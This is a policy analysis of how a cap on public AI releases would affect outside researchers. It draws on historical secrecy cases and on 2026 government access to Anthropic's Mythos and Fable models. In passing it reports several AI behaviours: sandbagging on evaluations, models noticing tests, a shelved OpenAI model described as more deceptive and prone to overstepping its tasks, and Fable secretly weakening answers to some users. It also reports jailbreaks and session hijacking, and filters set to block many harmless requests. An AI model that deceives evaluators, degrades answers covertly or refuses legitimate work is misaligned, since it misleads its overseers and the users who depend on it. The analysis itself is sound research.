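The study has several weaknesses as a guide to AI. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The orders also took away the right to sell or license an invention, so Gross's estimates combine the effects of lost information and lost profit. A release cap on AI would also cause both losses, but an academic who only wants to study a model would lose only the information.

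### What the count of secrecy orders measures

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 permanently authorized secrecy orders in peacetime, but officials must renew each order every year. According to patent office figures published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of September 2024.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
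|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a total of 6,543 secrecy orders for fiscal 2025, including 18 new orders on private inventors. The figure is unofficial but fits the trend.

Most of the orders in the total are old, because officials rescinded only 81 in five years. The total is also a poor measure of how much science the government hides. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest orders forbid export but allow other disclosure for legitimate business purposes. Those made up 145 of the 356 new orders in 2024. Most of the rest covered inventions that the government had made or paid for, so many were probably secret before anyone applied for a patent.

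*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the list of topics that can trigger a review is also classified. The last readable version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether new orders nearly tripled in 2024 because of more sensitive inventions, wider criteria or a batch of delayed paperwork.

The count of patent secrecy orders would be almost useless for detecting a hidden gap in AI, because a government laboratory doesn't need a patent to use its own model and companies usually protect training methods as trade secrets. A secret AI program could grow tenfold without leading to any new orders. The count does show that the government rarely imposes secrecy on private inventors in peacetime. It issued an average of about 15 such orders a year from 2020 to 2024, far below the wartime rate, so Gross's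 results describe a period when the power was used much more heavily than it is now.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

When war began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late and organizers canceled conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from the defeated countries, which kept the two groups apart for years longer.

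Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied how this affected research. They compiled lists of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914 and matched them with papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent compared with citations to work from the scientists' own country.

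Iaria and colleagues tested whether scientists knew about enemy research but refused to cite it by looking at citations to enemy papers from before the war. A patriotic scientist could have dropped those citations too, but they did not fall disproportionately. The most likely explanation is that scientists did not know what the other side had recently discovered.

The researchers then compared fields within countries. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from what became the enemy side, while American biologists had relied more on such research from home. The results imply that after 1914 the biochemists' yearly output in top journals fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

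Losing access to the best work did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of foreign research, ranked by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Output also fell 5 to 15 times more, in absolute terms, for scientists of above-median productivity than for the rest. If AI research works the same way, access to good public models would be a poor substitute for access to the strongest ones, and the most productive outside researchers would lose the most.

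War disrupted science in other ways, so the researchers tested several other explanations. The results held when they allowed for good and bad years in each field on each side. They also held when the researchers excluded chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work. In more than 6,500 obituaries, the researchers found no sign that scientists who relied on foreign research had died in unusual numbers. But the study measures the loss of new papers and ideas, whereas AI researchers under a ceiling would lose something they experiment on. Scientists on each side also still had a frontier of their own, which outside AI researchers would not have under a release cap.

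### Easier access to engineered mice

The mouse study examines what happened when access improved instead. Du Pont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. Academics knew about both from published papers, but Du Pont's license terms made them costly to use. In the late 1990s, the company signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that made access much easier for academics.

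*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked individual mice to the papers that first described them and tracked later papers citing those papers. The agreements made only some of the mice more accessible, so research on the others indicated what would probably have happened without the agreements. Follow-on research on the newly accessible mice rose significantly compared with the others.

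Most of the increase came from new directions rather than more work on familiar questions. One measure was the number of keywords that nobody had previously connected with a particular mouse. The American Economic Association, which published the paper, gives the example of a 1,001st citation that introduces a keyword absent from the first 1,000. Scientists usually add fewer new keywords as a subject ages, but the agreements led to a burst of them.

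Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered the field, and that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice. The second result is evidence against a common defense of restrictions, that people will stop making valuable tools if they have to share them cheaply. This evidence is weaker when applied to AI, because public grants pay for most academic mice, while companies spend billions of dollars on frontier models and have to earn that money back.

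The restrictions on mice were also mild. A scientist could read about a Cre-lox mouse, judge whether it was useful and negotiate for it, but no one can negotiate for access to a secret AI model without knowing it exists. The study is more relevant to how developers should treat the models a ceiling still allows. Giving academics cheap access to those models would probably bring in newcomers with different questions.

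### Cleared outsiders in the MEDEA program

A government can give some scientists access to secret data without making it public. In 1992, after Senator Al Gore asked for help with environmental research, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave about 70 scientists high-level clearances so they could examine data from spy satellites and the Navy. The group became known as MEDEA. *The MEDEA Program*, by Baker and Zall, tells its history. Both took part in the program, and one was a CIA officer.

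The scientists had to learn what the satellites could do before they could request useful data. The oceanographer Walter Munk pointed out that pictures of military targets were little help to someone who studied oceans. The intelligence agencies then took about 1,800 new images of sea ice, glaciers, forests and other subjects they normally ignored. At first only the cleared scientists could see these images.

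Next, to release the images without revealing how good the satellites were, technicians reduced them to a resolution of 1 meter with a method that kept anyone from recovering the original sharpness. In February 1995, President Clinton also released more than 800,000 pictures from the earliest spy satellites, which extended the civilian satellite record back by 12 years. At MEDEA's request, the Navy released the rest of its satellite measurements of sea height, which scientists used to make the first detailed digital map of the world's ocean floor. The map showed a previously unknown chain of undersea mountains 1,600 kilometers long.

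The best-known result concerned Arctic ice. Navy submarines used upward-pointing sonar to find places where they could safely surface, so they had recorded the depth of the ice above them for decades. The Navy released these records only for an area between Alaska and the North Pole called the "Gore Box", according to the National Science Foundation's *Newly Declassified Submarine Data Will Help Study of Arctic Ice* (1998). The release covered about 20 voyages.

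*Thinning of the Arctic sea-ice cover* (Rothrock, Yu and Maykut, 1999) compared submarine measurements from 1958 to 1976 with others from 1993 to 1997. At the end of the summer melt, the average depth of ice below the waterline had shrunk by 1.3 meters, from 3.1 to 1.8. *Climate Clues in the Ice* (Schmidt, 2000) reports that Rothrock, a leading specialist, had expected a loss of about half a meter. The likely measurement error was less than 0.3 meters, but there were too few data between 1976 and 1993 to show when the ice had thinned.

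*The decline in arctic sea-ice thickness* (Rothrock, Percival and Wensnahan, 2008) filled that gap with more records, from 34 American submarine voyages between 1975 and 2000 that covered about half the Arctic Ocean. The University of Washington's *On thin ice* (2015) summarizes the result as a 36 percent fall in average thickness over those years. Data from satellites, aircraft and instruments under the ice later confirmed the decline. Satellites had long measured the area of the ice but not its thickness. In Physics Today's *Submarines afford a view from below the Arctic*, one polar scientist said that without the submarines, researchers would not have appreciated how much the ice had thinned.

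Declassification deserves only part of the credit. The 1990s voyages that Rothrock used in 1999 were part of a program in which the Navy carried out surveys for civilian scientists. Baker and Zall helped run MEDEA and had reason to emphasize its successes. But the data were real and changed what the public knew about the climate, and outside scientists could reanalyze them.

MEDEA depended heavily on political support. It closed in 2001, restarted in 2008 with 45 scientists and closed again in 2015. During the first closure, the satellites kept photographing the Arctic sites for eight years because nobody had canceled the order. In July 2009, the National Academy of Sciences recommended releasing the ice images, and the government released them the same day, according to SEJ's *Declassified Ice Photos Document Climate Change* (2009). Officials could evidently have released them safely some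 time earlier.

A similar program for AI could let cleared outsiders test a secret model and publish reduced versions of their results. They might report that a safety method had failed without describing the task or the model's full abilities. Such results would go out of date much faster than the ice records, which were still valuable after 40 years because nobody can go back and measure the ice of 1958. The government would also have much more reason to hide a dangerous flaw in a model its own agencies were using than it had to hide the ice's thickness once the submarines' routes were no longer sensitive.

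### Which safety research needs the strongest models

Under a ceiling, AI safety researchers outside companies and governments could no longer study some topics but could still study others. They can only measure what the strongest model can do by testing it. If a weaker model fails to design a pathogen or break into a protected network, researchers learn little about whether a model ten times more capable would also fail. They also learn little from weaker models about deception that requires skill. A model has to notice that it is being tested before it can behave well just for the test, so a weak model's honest behavior may only mean that it did not notice.

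Other work can use weaker models, and some of it is better done with open-weight ones, because anyone with a model's parameters can examine its internal calculations, retrain it or remove its safeguards, while customers of a closed model see only its answers.

| Research | Suitable models |
|---|---|
| Measuring the most dangerous abilities available | The strongest model, without its usual refusals |
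| Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it notices a test | The strongest model, ideally with its written reasoning |
| Developing ways to read a model's internal activity | Open-weight models of moderate size |
| Testing whether retraining removes safeguards | Open-weight models |
| Designing monitors for untrustworthy agents | Weaker models at first, then the model to be monitored |

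Inventing a method doesn't prove that it works. For example, a university could design a lie detector using an open-weight model, but someone would have to test it on a secret model before anyone relied on it there.

### The access that outside testers have had

Outsiders have tested frontier models with the developers' permission, usually for a short time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR needed this information because a model that deliberately performed badly in tests would look safe to anyone who saw only its scores. METR explained in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that it had access under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the published report.

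Government institutes have had deeper access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests by the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer. They could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the model. The British testers worked with versions of the safeguards that the public could not use. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the Americans found within one business day. That is a good argument for giving outsiders early access, though OpenAI chose which successes to publicize.

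The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 models and broken the safeguards of every one, but that the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. Outsiders could see that trend only because the same team had tested many models in a row.

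All this access depends on the developer's consent, as the British institute found when Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1. Most university researchers have even less access and use the same products as other customers. They can study open-weight models without anyone's permission, but if the law also covered downloads, they would lose that freedom for models above the ceiling.

### Falling behind, or catching up with a stable public tier

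One prediction is that a ceiling would leave outside safety researchers studying obsolete systems. In the growth model, a state with full access to internal models is about ten times ahead of these researchers within a year. The scientists of 1914 produced much less when they lost access to only part of the world's frontier research. Independent testers would also have no examples of failures that appear only in more capable models.

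The opposite prediction is that a cap would give outside researchers time to do their work properly. A careful study of a model can take a year or more, and by then its developer has usually replaced the model. If public models stopped changing, researchers could repeat each other's experiments and examine one system for years, as biologists do with the same strains of mice. Cheap access to a stable set of models might also attract newcomers, as it did to the mouse research that Murray and colleagues studied. If a training cap also bound governments, researchers would have models as capable as any in use, and their findings would not need to apply to stronger ones.

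If the state tier kept advancing, the value of this extra time would depend on whether findings transfer to stronger models. The evidence is mixed. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), used small open-weight models to find strings of text that made a model ignore its safeguards. The same strings worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 87.9 percent of cases and on GPT-4 in 53.6 percent, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2.1 percent. The small models were trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models. A government model with secret training data might resemble public models even less than Claude 2 resembled these small ones.

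Methods for reading a model's internal activity have also carried over from small models to commercial ones. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers showed they could separate the activity of a tiny language model into parts with recognizable meanings. By May 2024 they had done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, though their description of it was far from complete. Academics could have invented the technique, but only people with access to Claude's parameters could test it on Claude.

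Predictions about behavior have been less reliable. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) re-examined 11 tasks on which larger models had performed worse than smaller ones. It added models trained with five times as much computing power and found that performance kept declining on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grows four- or fivefold a year, so about one year of growth was enough to overturn most of those trends. The tasks were mostly simple language puzzles, so findings about deception might not reverse as quickly.

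Stronger models may also make the tests less reliable. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish records of tests from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. A safety test that works on a public model could therefore fail on a stronger state model that recognizes it as a test.

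On this evidence, a stable public tier would probably help researchers develop methods more than it would help them predict what stronger systems will do. Only people with access to both tiers could test whether those methods still work above the ceiling. Cleared outsiders could run a published test on a secret model every few months and announce whether the public result still held, which would reveal less than a description of the model's abilities. If officials refused to allow this, researchers could spend years improving a lie detector without knowing that it had stopped working on the government's model in the first year.

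## Observations of AI held above the public tier in 2026

Even without a cap on public AI, outside researchers in 2026 were usually studying something weaker than the strongest AI. Companies worked with their best models for weeks or months before selling them, and a few government agencies got access before the public did. Much of what outsiders know about that year comes from company announcements and anonymous officials.

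### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for several standard problems in computer science. One of them, 3SUM, is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and decades of research had failed to lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. The paper credits Anthropic's Claude with discovering the algorithm, and Vassilevska Williams wrote in a separate note that this was an internal model.

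The saving is a factor of *n*^0.0008, or less than 2 percent for a billion numbers, and the algorithm has so much fixed overhead that it would probably be slower in practice. The result is still evidence of Claude's ability, because the two researchers had already tried similar approaches with other methods of multiplying matrices and failed. Claude succeeded with a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith, who also helped design DES. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so readers can know that the algorithm works without trusting Anthropic's account of its model.

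In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, to solve ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Like a factoring record, these solutions set a lower bound on what the unreleased model can do, but outsiders seldom learn how often such a model fails. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

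Customers could use GPT-6 Astra by September, so OpenAI's internal lead with that model was probably one or two months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, this would make the internal model's time horizon 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as that of the best public model. The lead may have been longer, because OpenAI had no reason to announce the model as soon as it worked.

A company's advantage comes from the scale at which it can run a model as well as from the model itself. In September, OpenAI used large teams of agents, running on another internal model, to work on several problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents solved it about 88 hours after the first one started. They produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on that problem and 300 billion across all the problems. Willison calculated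 that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes work at about $6.5 million. Few university departments could pay for an experiment of that size even if OpenAI sold them access to the same model.

Companies also hold back models they don't trust. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within the tasks it was given. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In those weeks, the public could not study the shelved model's failures, which would have been especially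 useful to safety researchers. There are no reports that a government agency used the model, so it was above the public tier but not in the state tier.

### Who had Mythos in the spring

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a model available to some agencies but not to the public. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave around 40 organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program meant to fix flaws before attackers found them, but named only 12 of the organizations.

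The NSA was one of the unnamed organizations, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* on the agency's use of the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then trying to cut Anthropic out of military work as a "supply chain risk". The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main agency helping to protect American banks, power plants and other civilian systems, did not have Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the agency. An intelligence agency that also attacks foreign networks already had the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, though it is unclear whether this explains the delay. Anthropic said it had briefed both CISA and the Commerce Department on what Mythos could do. Commerce's testing center had reportedly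 begun its tests, while the Treasury was still negotiating for access.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June. It estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, so at the past rate of progress such a model would have appeared around November. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws much less clear. The estimate covers only one skill and measures the model's distance from a trend line, not its lead over the best rival model. But it shows that a single unreleased model can be ahead of trend by more than the usual delay between building a model and selling it.

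The NSA was reportedly using Mythos in offensive cyber operations or exploring doing so. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, and described the agency as already using Mythos in offensive operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* drew on the same report but wrote that the agency was exploring such operations, and that nobody had established whether it used the model in live ones. It also reported that the NSA had first used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's.

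Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that an unnamed official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that authorized testers had used Mythos to probe internal networks. Both accounts describe Mythos being used against sensitive government systems, but they differ on how well it did, and outsiders could not examine the test results.

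### Fable 5 as a deliberately weakened release

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Around that time, the Glasswing program grew to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

The arrangement resembled civilian GPS before 2000, when the public signal included a deliberate error. Smaller AI systems screened each Fable conversation and blocked requests that looked risky. Anthropic set these filters to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety, so Fable was noticeably worse than Mythos even for legitimate security work.

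Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* reports that Anthropic apologized on June 11 after it emerged that Fable had been secretly limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy its technology. Those users got weaker answers than the model they paid for could give. An outside researcher whom the company wrongly suspected could therefore have underestimated the public model and misjudged the gap between what companies sell and what they have.

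### The export order of June 12

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how quickly the government acted. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, or jailbroken it. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

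Anthropic did not comply, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreigner, in the United States or abroad, could use either version. This covered foreign governments and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not ban use by Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. but could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other, less capable models.

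In Axios' *Scoop* on the order, an administration official justified it by saying that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the "national security apparatus is hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. In another report, an official added that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. An executive order issued ten days earlier had made government testing voluntary, but one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the new policy amounted to a licensing regime.

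The jailbreak was weak evidence of danger. Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known. It later tested older and cheaper models on the same material. Several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

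Other accounts give different motives. Ferren writes that the White House had also learned of unauthorized people gaining access to the restricted models. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* relays press reports that officials were worried about SK Telecom, a South Korean company with suspected ties to China that had received Mythos 5 through Glasswing. This is second-hand, but concern about a foreign company would explain a rule against foreign users better than the jailbreak does, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak equally well. Officials may well have been worried about both.

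The explanation about hardening the government's own systems matters most for the question of hidden gaps. On that reading, the state was restricting the public tier to give itself a head start, and the restriction resembles the temporary limits in the 2020 satellite rule.

### Partial return to trusted partners

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, while Fable stayed off for everyone. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* cites a letter in which Lutnick approved access for "certain trusted partners". The Commerce Department did not say how many there were or how it had chosen them. Bove (2026) put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

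The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

| From | General public | Selected organizations | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, about 40 organizations | Reportedly had Mythos Preview |
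| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Parts of the agency had Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Opus 4.8 and older models | Mythos 5 withdrawn | Parts lost Mythos 5, but earlier versions may have stayed |
| June 26 | Opus 4.8 and older models | Mythos 5, reportedly over 100 | Not reported |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, with more partners under discussion | Not reported |

The five days from June 26 to July 1 come closest to a release cap with a state exemption. Officials had limited public access and were deciding who could use better AI, based on criteria they did not publish.

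### What 18 days can show about state dependence

The order also cut off part of the government. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5, and that the agency's testers could no longer use Mythos because their authority came through Project Glasswing. The analysts lost the model because the company that supplied it had withdrawn it, even though they are American citizens and the rule against foreign users did not apply to them.

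Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* seems to contradict this, since its sources did not believe the shutdown affected the NSA's version. The most likely explanation is that the reports concern different models. Breaking Defense was describing Mythos Preview, which the agency had used since the spring, and one of Defense One's sources also thought the NSA might still have earlier versions under prior arrangements. But the official who spoke about the testers did not distinguish between models, so this doesn't fully resolve the contradiction. If Preview kept working, the NSA may have been running it on its own computers, but no published account describes the arrangement.

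The suspension is good evidence that a state program that borrows its models can lose the newest one overnight, even because of its own government's actions. It is much weaker evidence of how an agency would cope with a long interruption. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, frontier time horizons grow by only about 12 percent in 18 days, so an agency that fell back on a model from April had little time to fall behind. Anthropic could also keep training its next model during the suspension, although its foreign employees could not use the restricted ones.

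Events before June are better evidence of longer dependence. When President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave them six months. Breaking Defense took this as an admission of how much some military users relied on Claude for programming and, reportedly, for planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. A presidential memorandum in June told agencies to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies but allowed waivers where national security required them. If the government had owned an equally good model, it would have had little need for the delay or the waivers.

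Anthropic came out of the dispute more closely tied to the government, because the short limit on the public tier had led it to offer the state more privileged access. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, engineers to work beside government testers, dedicated teams for shared priorities, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. These commitments were voluntary and mostly concerned testing.

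### Money, computers and staff

Government programs are much smaller than company ones on almost every public measure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. That is about 55 times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones and other vehicles. The comparison is crude because the companies' total also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and the Pentagon figure leaves out intelligence agencies' classified AI budgets.

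Individual contracts show a similar imbalance. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. According to a filing reported by Fortune, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day. The entire agreement was therefore worth at most little more than one day's revenue. These figures make it hard to believe that Anthropic relied on the military for money, although Bove writes that it "still relies heavily on federal contracts". Officials had more influence through orders like the one in June, which threatened Anthropic's sales to everybody else.

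The gap in computing power between companies and the government is smaller if the government's plans are included. The largest operating AI data center in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, whose computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Livermore laboratory uses for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts. Under the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, Argonne National Laboratory is to get a machine called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Solstice would need about 150 megawatts, less than a sixth of what Colossus 2 can draw.

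Even these government machines depend on private partners. Nvidia and Oracle are building Solstice with the Energy Department, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements for the Genesis Mission with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The largest announced expansion of government computing is Amazon's November 2025 plan to invest up to $50 billion in data centers for federal agencies. The plan would add about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, some of it for secret and top secret work. If Amazon builds all of it, agencies will have access to more computing power than Colossus 2 had in September 2026, though it will be spread over several sites and shared among many users.

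The Energy Department's laboratories have about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, far more than any AI company employs in research. Most of them are experts in physics, chemistry or weapons, and very few have trained a frontier model. They could add a great deal to what a model can do in their own fields, the asset gain that Goemans and colleagues describe, but they couldn't easily replace the people who build the model. The presence of half a dozen Anthropic engineers at the NSA suggests that even the country's largest employer of mathematicians wanted the developer's help.

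Companies have also supplied models to classified networks. Anthropic made Claude available there in 2024 through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud, and in early 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A model installed on a government machine is harder for the developer to withdraw than one that runs on the developer's servers. It also stays the same until the developer delivers a better one.

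In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint written a month before Mythos appeared, Grogan (2026) argues that commercial AI and a classified national security track are separating permanently, and that a government can free itself from companies by holding a model's parameters. The second claim is right in that a company can't switch off a copy the government holds. But Grogan assumed that open-weight models had already caught up with the best commercial ones. If they had, the NSA could have downloaded a substitute for Mythos and wouldn't have needed a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted. The preprint also doesn't measure what the classified track can do.

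### What outsiders can see of China's programs

Ferren, a former Defense Department official, cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lag at four to eight months, and Amodei puts it at six to twelve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lag of three to eight months means the best American models have time horizons 1.8 to 4.7 times as long as China's.

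All these estimates are based on models that people outside China can test. Many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, which makes the Chinese public tier unusually easy to measure, perhaps easier than the American one, but outsiders can't use those parameters to measure unreleased Chinese models. If a Chinese company had an internal model two months ahead of its public one, and the army could use it, the Chinese state tier would be two months closer to the American public tier than estimated. American internal models would have a similar lead, so the distance between the two state tiers could be the same, larger or smaller.

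Outsiders learn about Chinese military AI mainly from purchasing records. CSET examined nearly 3,000 contract notices for military AI from 2023 and 2024, and found that the army was buying from private companies and universities as well as from its traditional state-owned suppliers. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted an old open-weight model from Meta for military use. In 2025, it found a number of military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. These findings suggest that the Chinese state tier also relies largely on outside technology, some of it from American companies. But the army publishes notices for ordinary purchases, and would be very unlikely to publish them for a secret program to train a frontier model.

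Spending in China follows the American pattern on a smaller scale. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. A month later, a single technology company, Alibaba, said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI equipment over three years. Chinese companies have less power to refuse their government than American ones, since a 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist with intelligence work. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to become public there, so outsiders would not see the kind of evidence that showed how much the NSA depended on Mythos.

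Theft makes the lag even harder to estimate. If the unauthorized users that Ferren mentions worked for a foreign government, it could already have used an American model above the public tier. Anthropic would cut off a stolen account once it noticed the theft, but it could not cut off someone who had copied the model's parameters. There is no public report that anyone took the parameters of Mythos.

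### Whether a training cap would hold the state back

The events of 2026 fit the view that the American state tier consists mostly of models borrowed from companies. The NSA worked with a company's engineers to use its model, and lost part of its access when the company shut the model down. If a training cap stopped Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from building stronger models, agencies would keep the ones they had and could improve them with secret data and tools, but they would have no new ones to borrow.

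The main weakness of this view is that an agency's use of a company's model is easier to detect than a secret model of its own. Reporters learned that the NSA was using Mythos because the supplier was a private company in a public dispute with the Pentagon. An agency could use Mythos for one purpose and a secret model of its own for another, or study Mythos because it expected adversaries to have something similar. A secret American model at the frontier is still unlikely, because it would have needed hundreds of specialists and a data center comparable to the companies' largest, in a year when companies were competing for both. But an agency could well have a smaller secret model that is better than Mythos at one narrow task, such as sorting intercepted messages.

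If a ceiling made it impossible for officials to borrow advanced models from companies, the government could afford to fund their development itself, even if officials now borrow because it is cheap. Grogan cites a 2024 projection by Amodei that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, at most about 1 percent of an American defense budget of roughly $1 trillion. Running an entire company costs more. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply quarterly costs of about $17.6 billion, or about $70 billion a year, equal to 7 percent of the defense budget. Much of that pays for serving customers, who would presumably keep buying capped models, so the government would need to cover only part of it.

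Exempting an existing developer from the cap would be faster than building an equivalent one. The company already has the chips, data and staff, and a training cap would leave many of the staff without work. Officials would only have to declare that training under a government contract did not count as commercial. The June order shows that the American government can make a frontier developer restrict a model within a day. Forcing a developer to build a model is harder, because the work depends on staff who can resign.

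The order exposed this problem by accident. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, but it didn't last long enough to test his prediction. A classified program would exclude most of the same people for years, and many eligible employees might not want to join, given how many had signed the July letter. A government that took over a developer could therefore get all of its computers and parameters at once but only some of its researchers.

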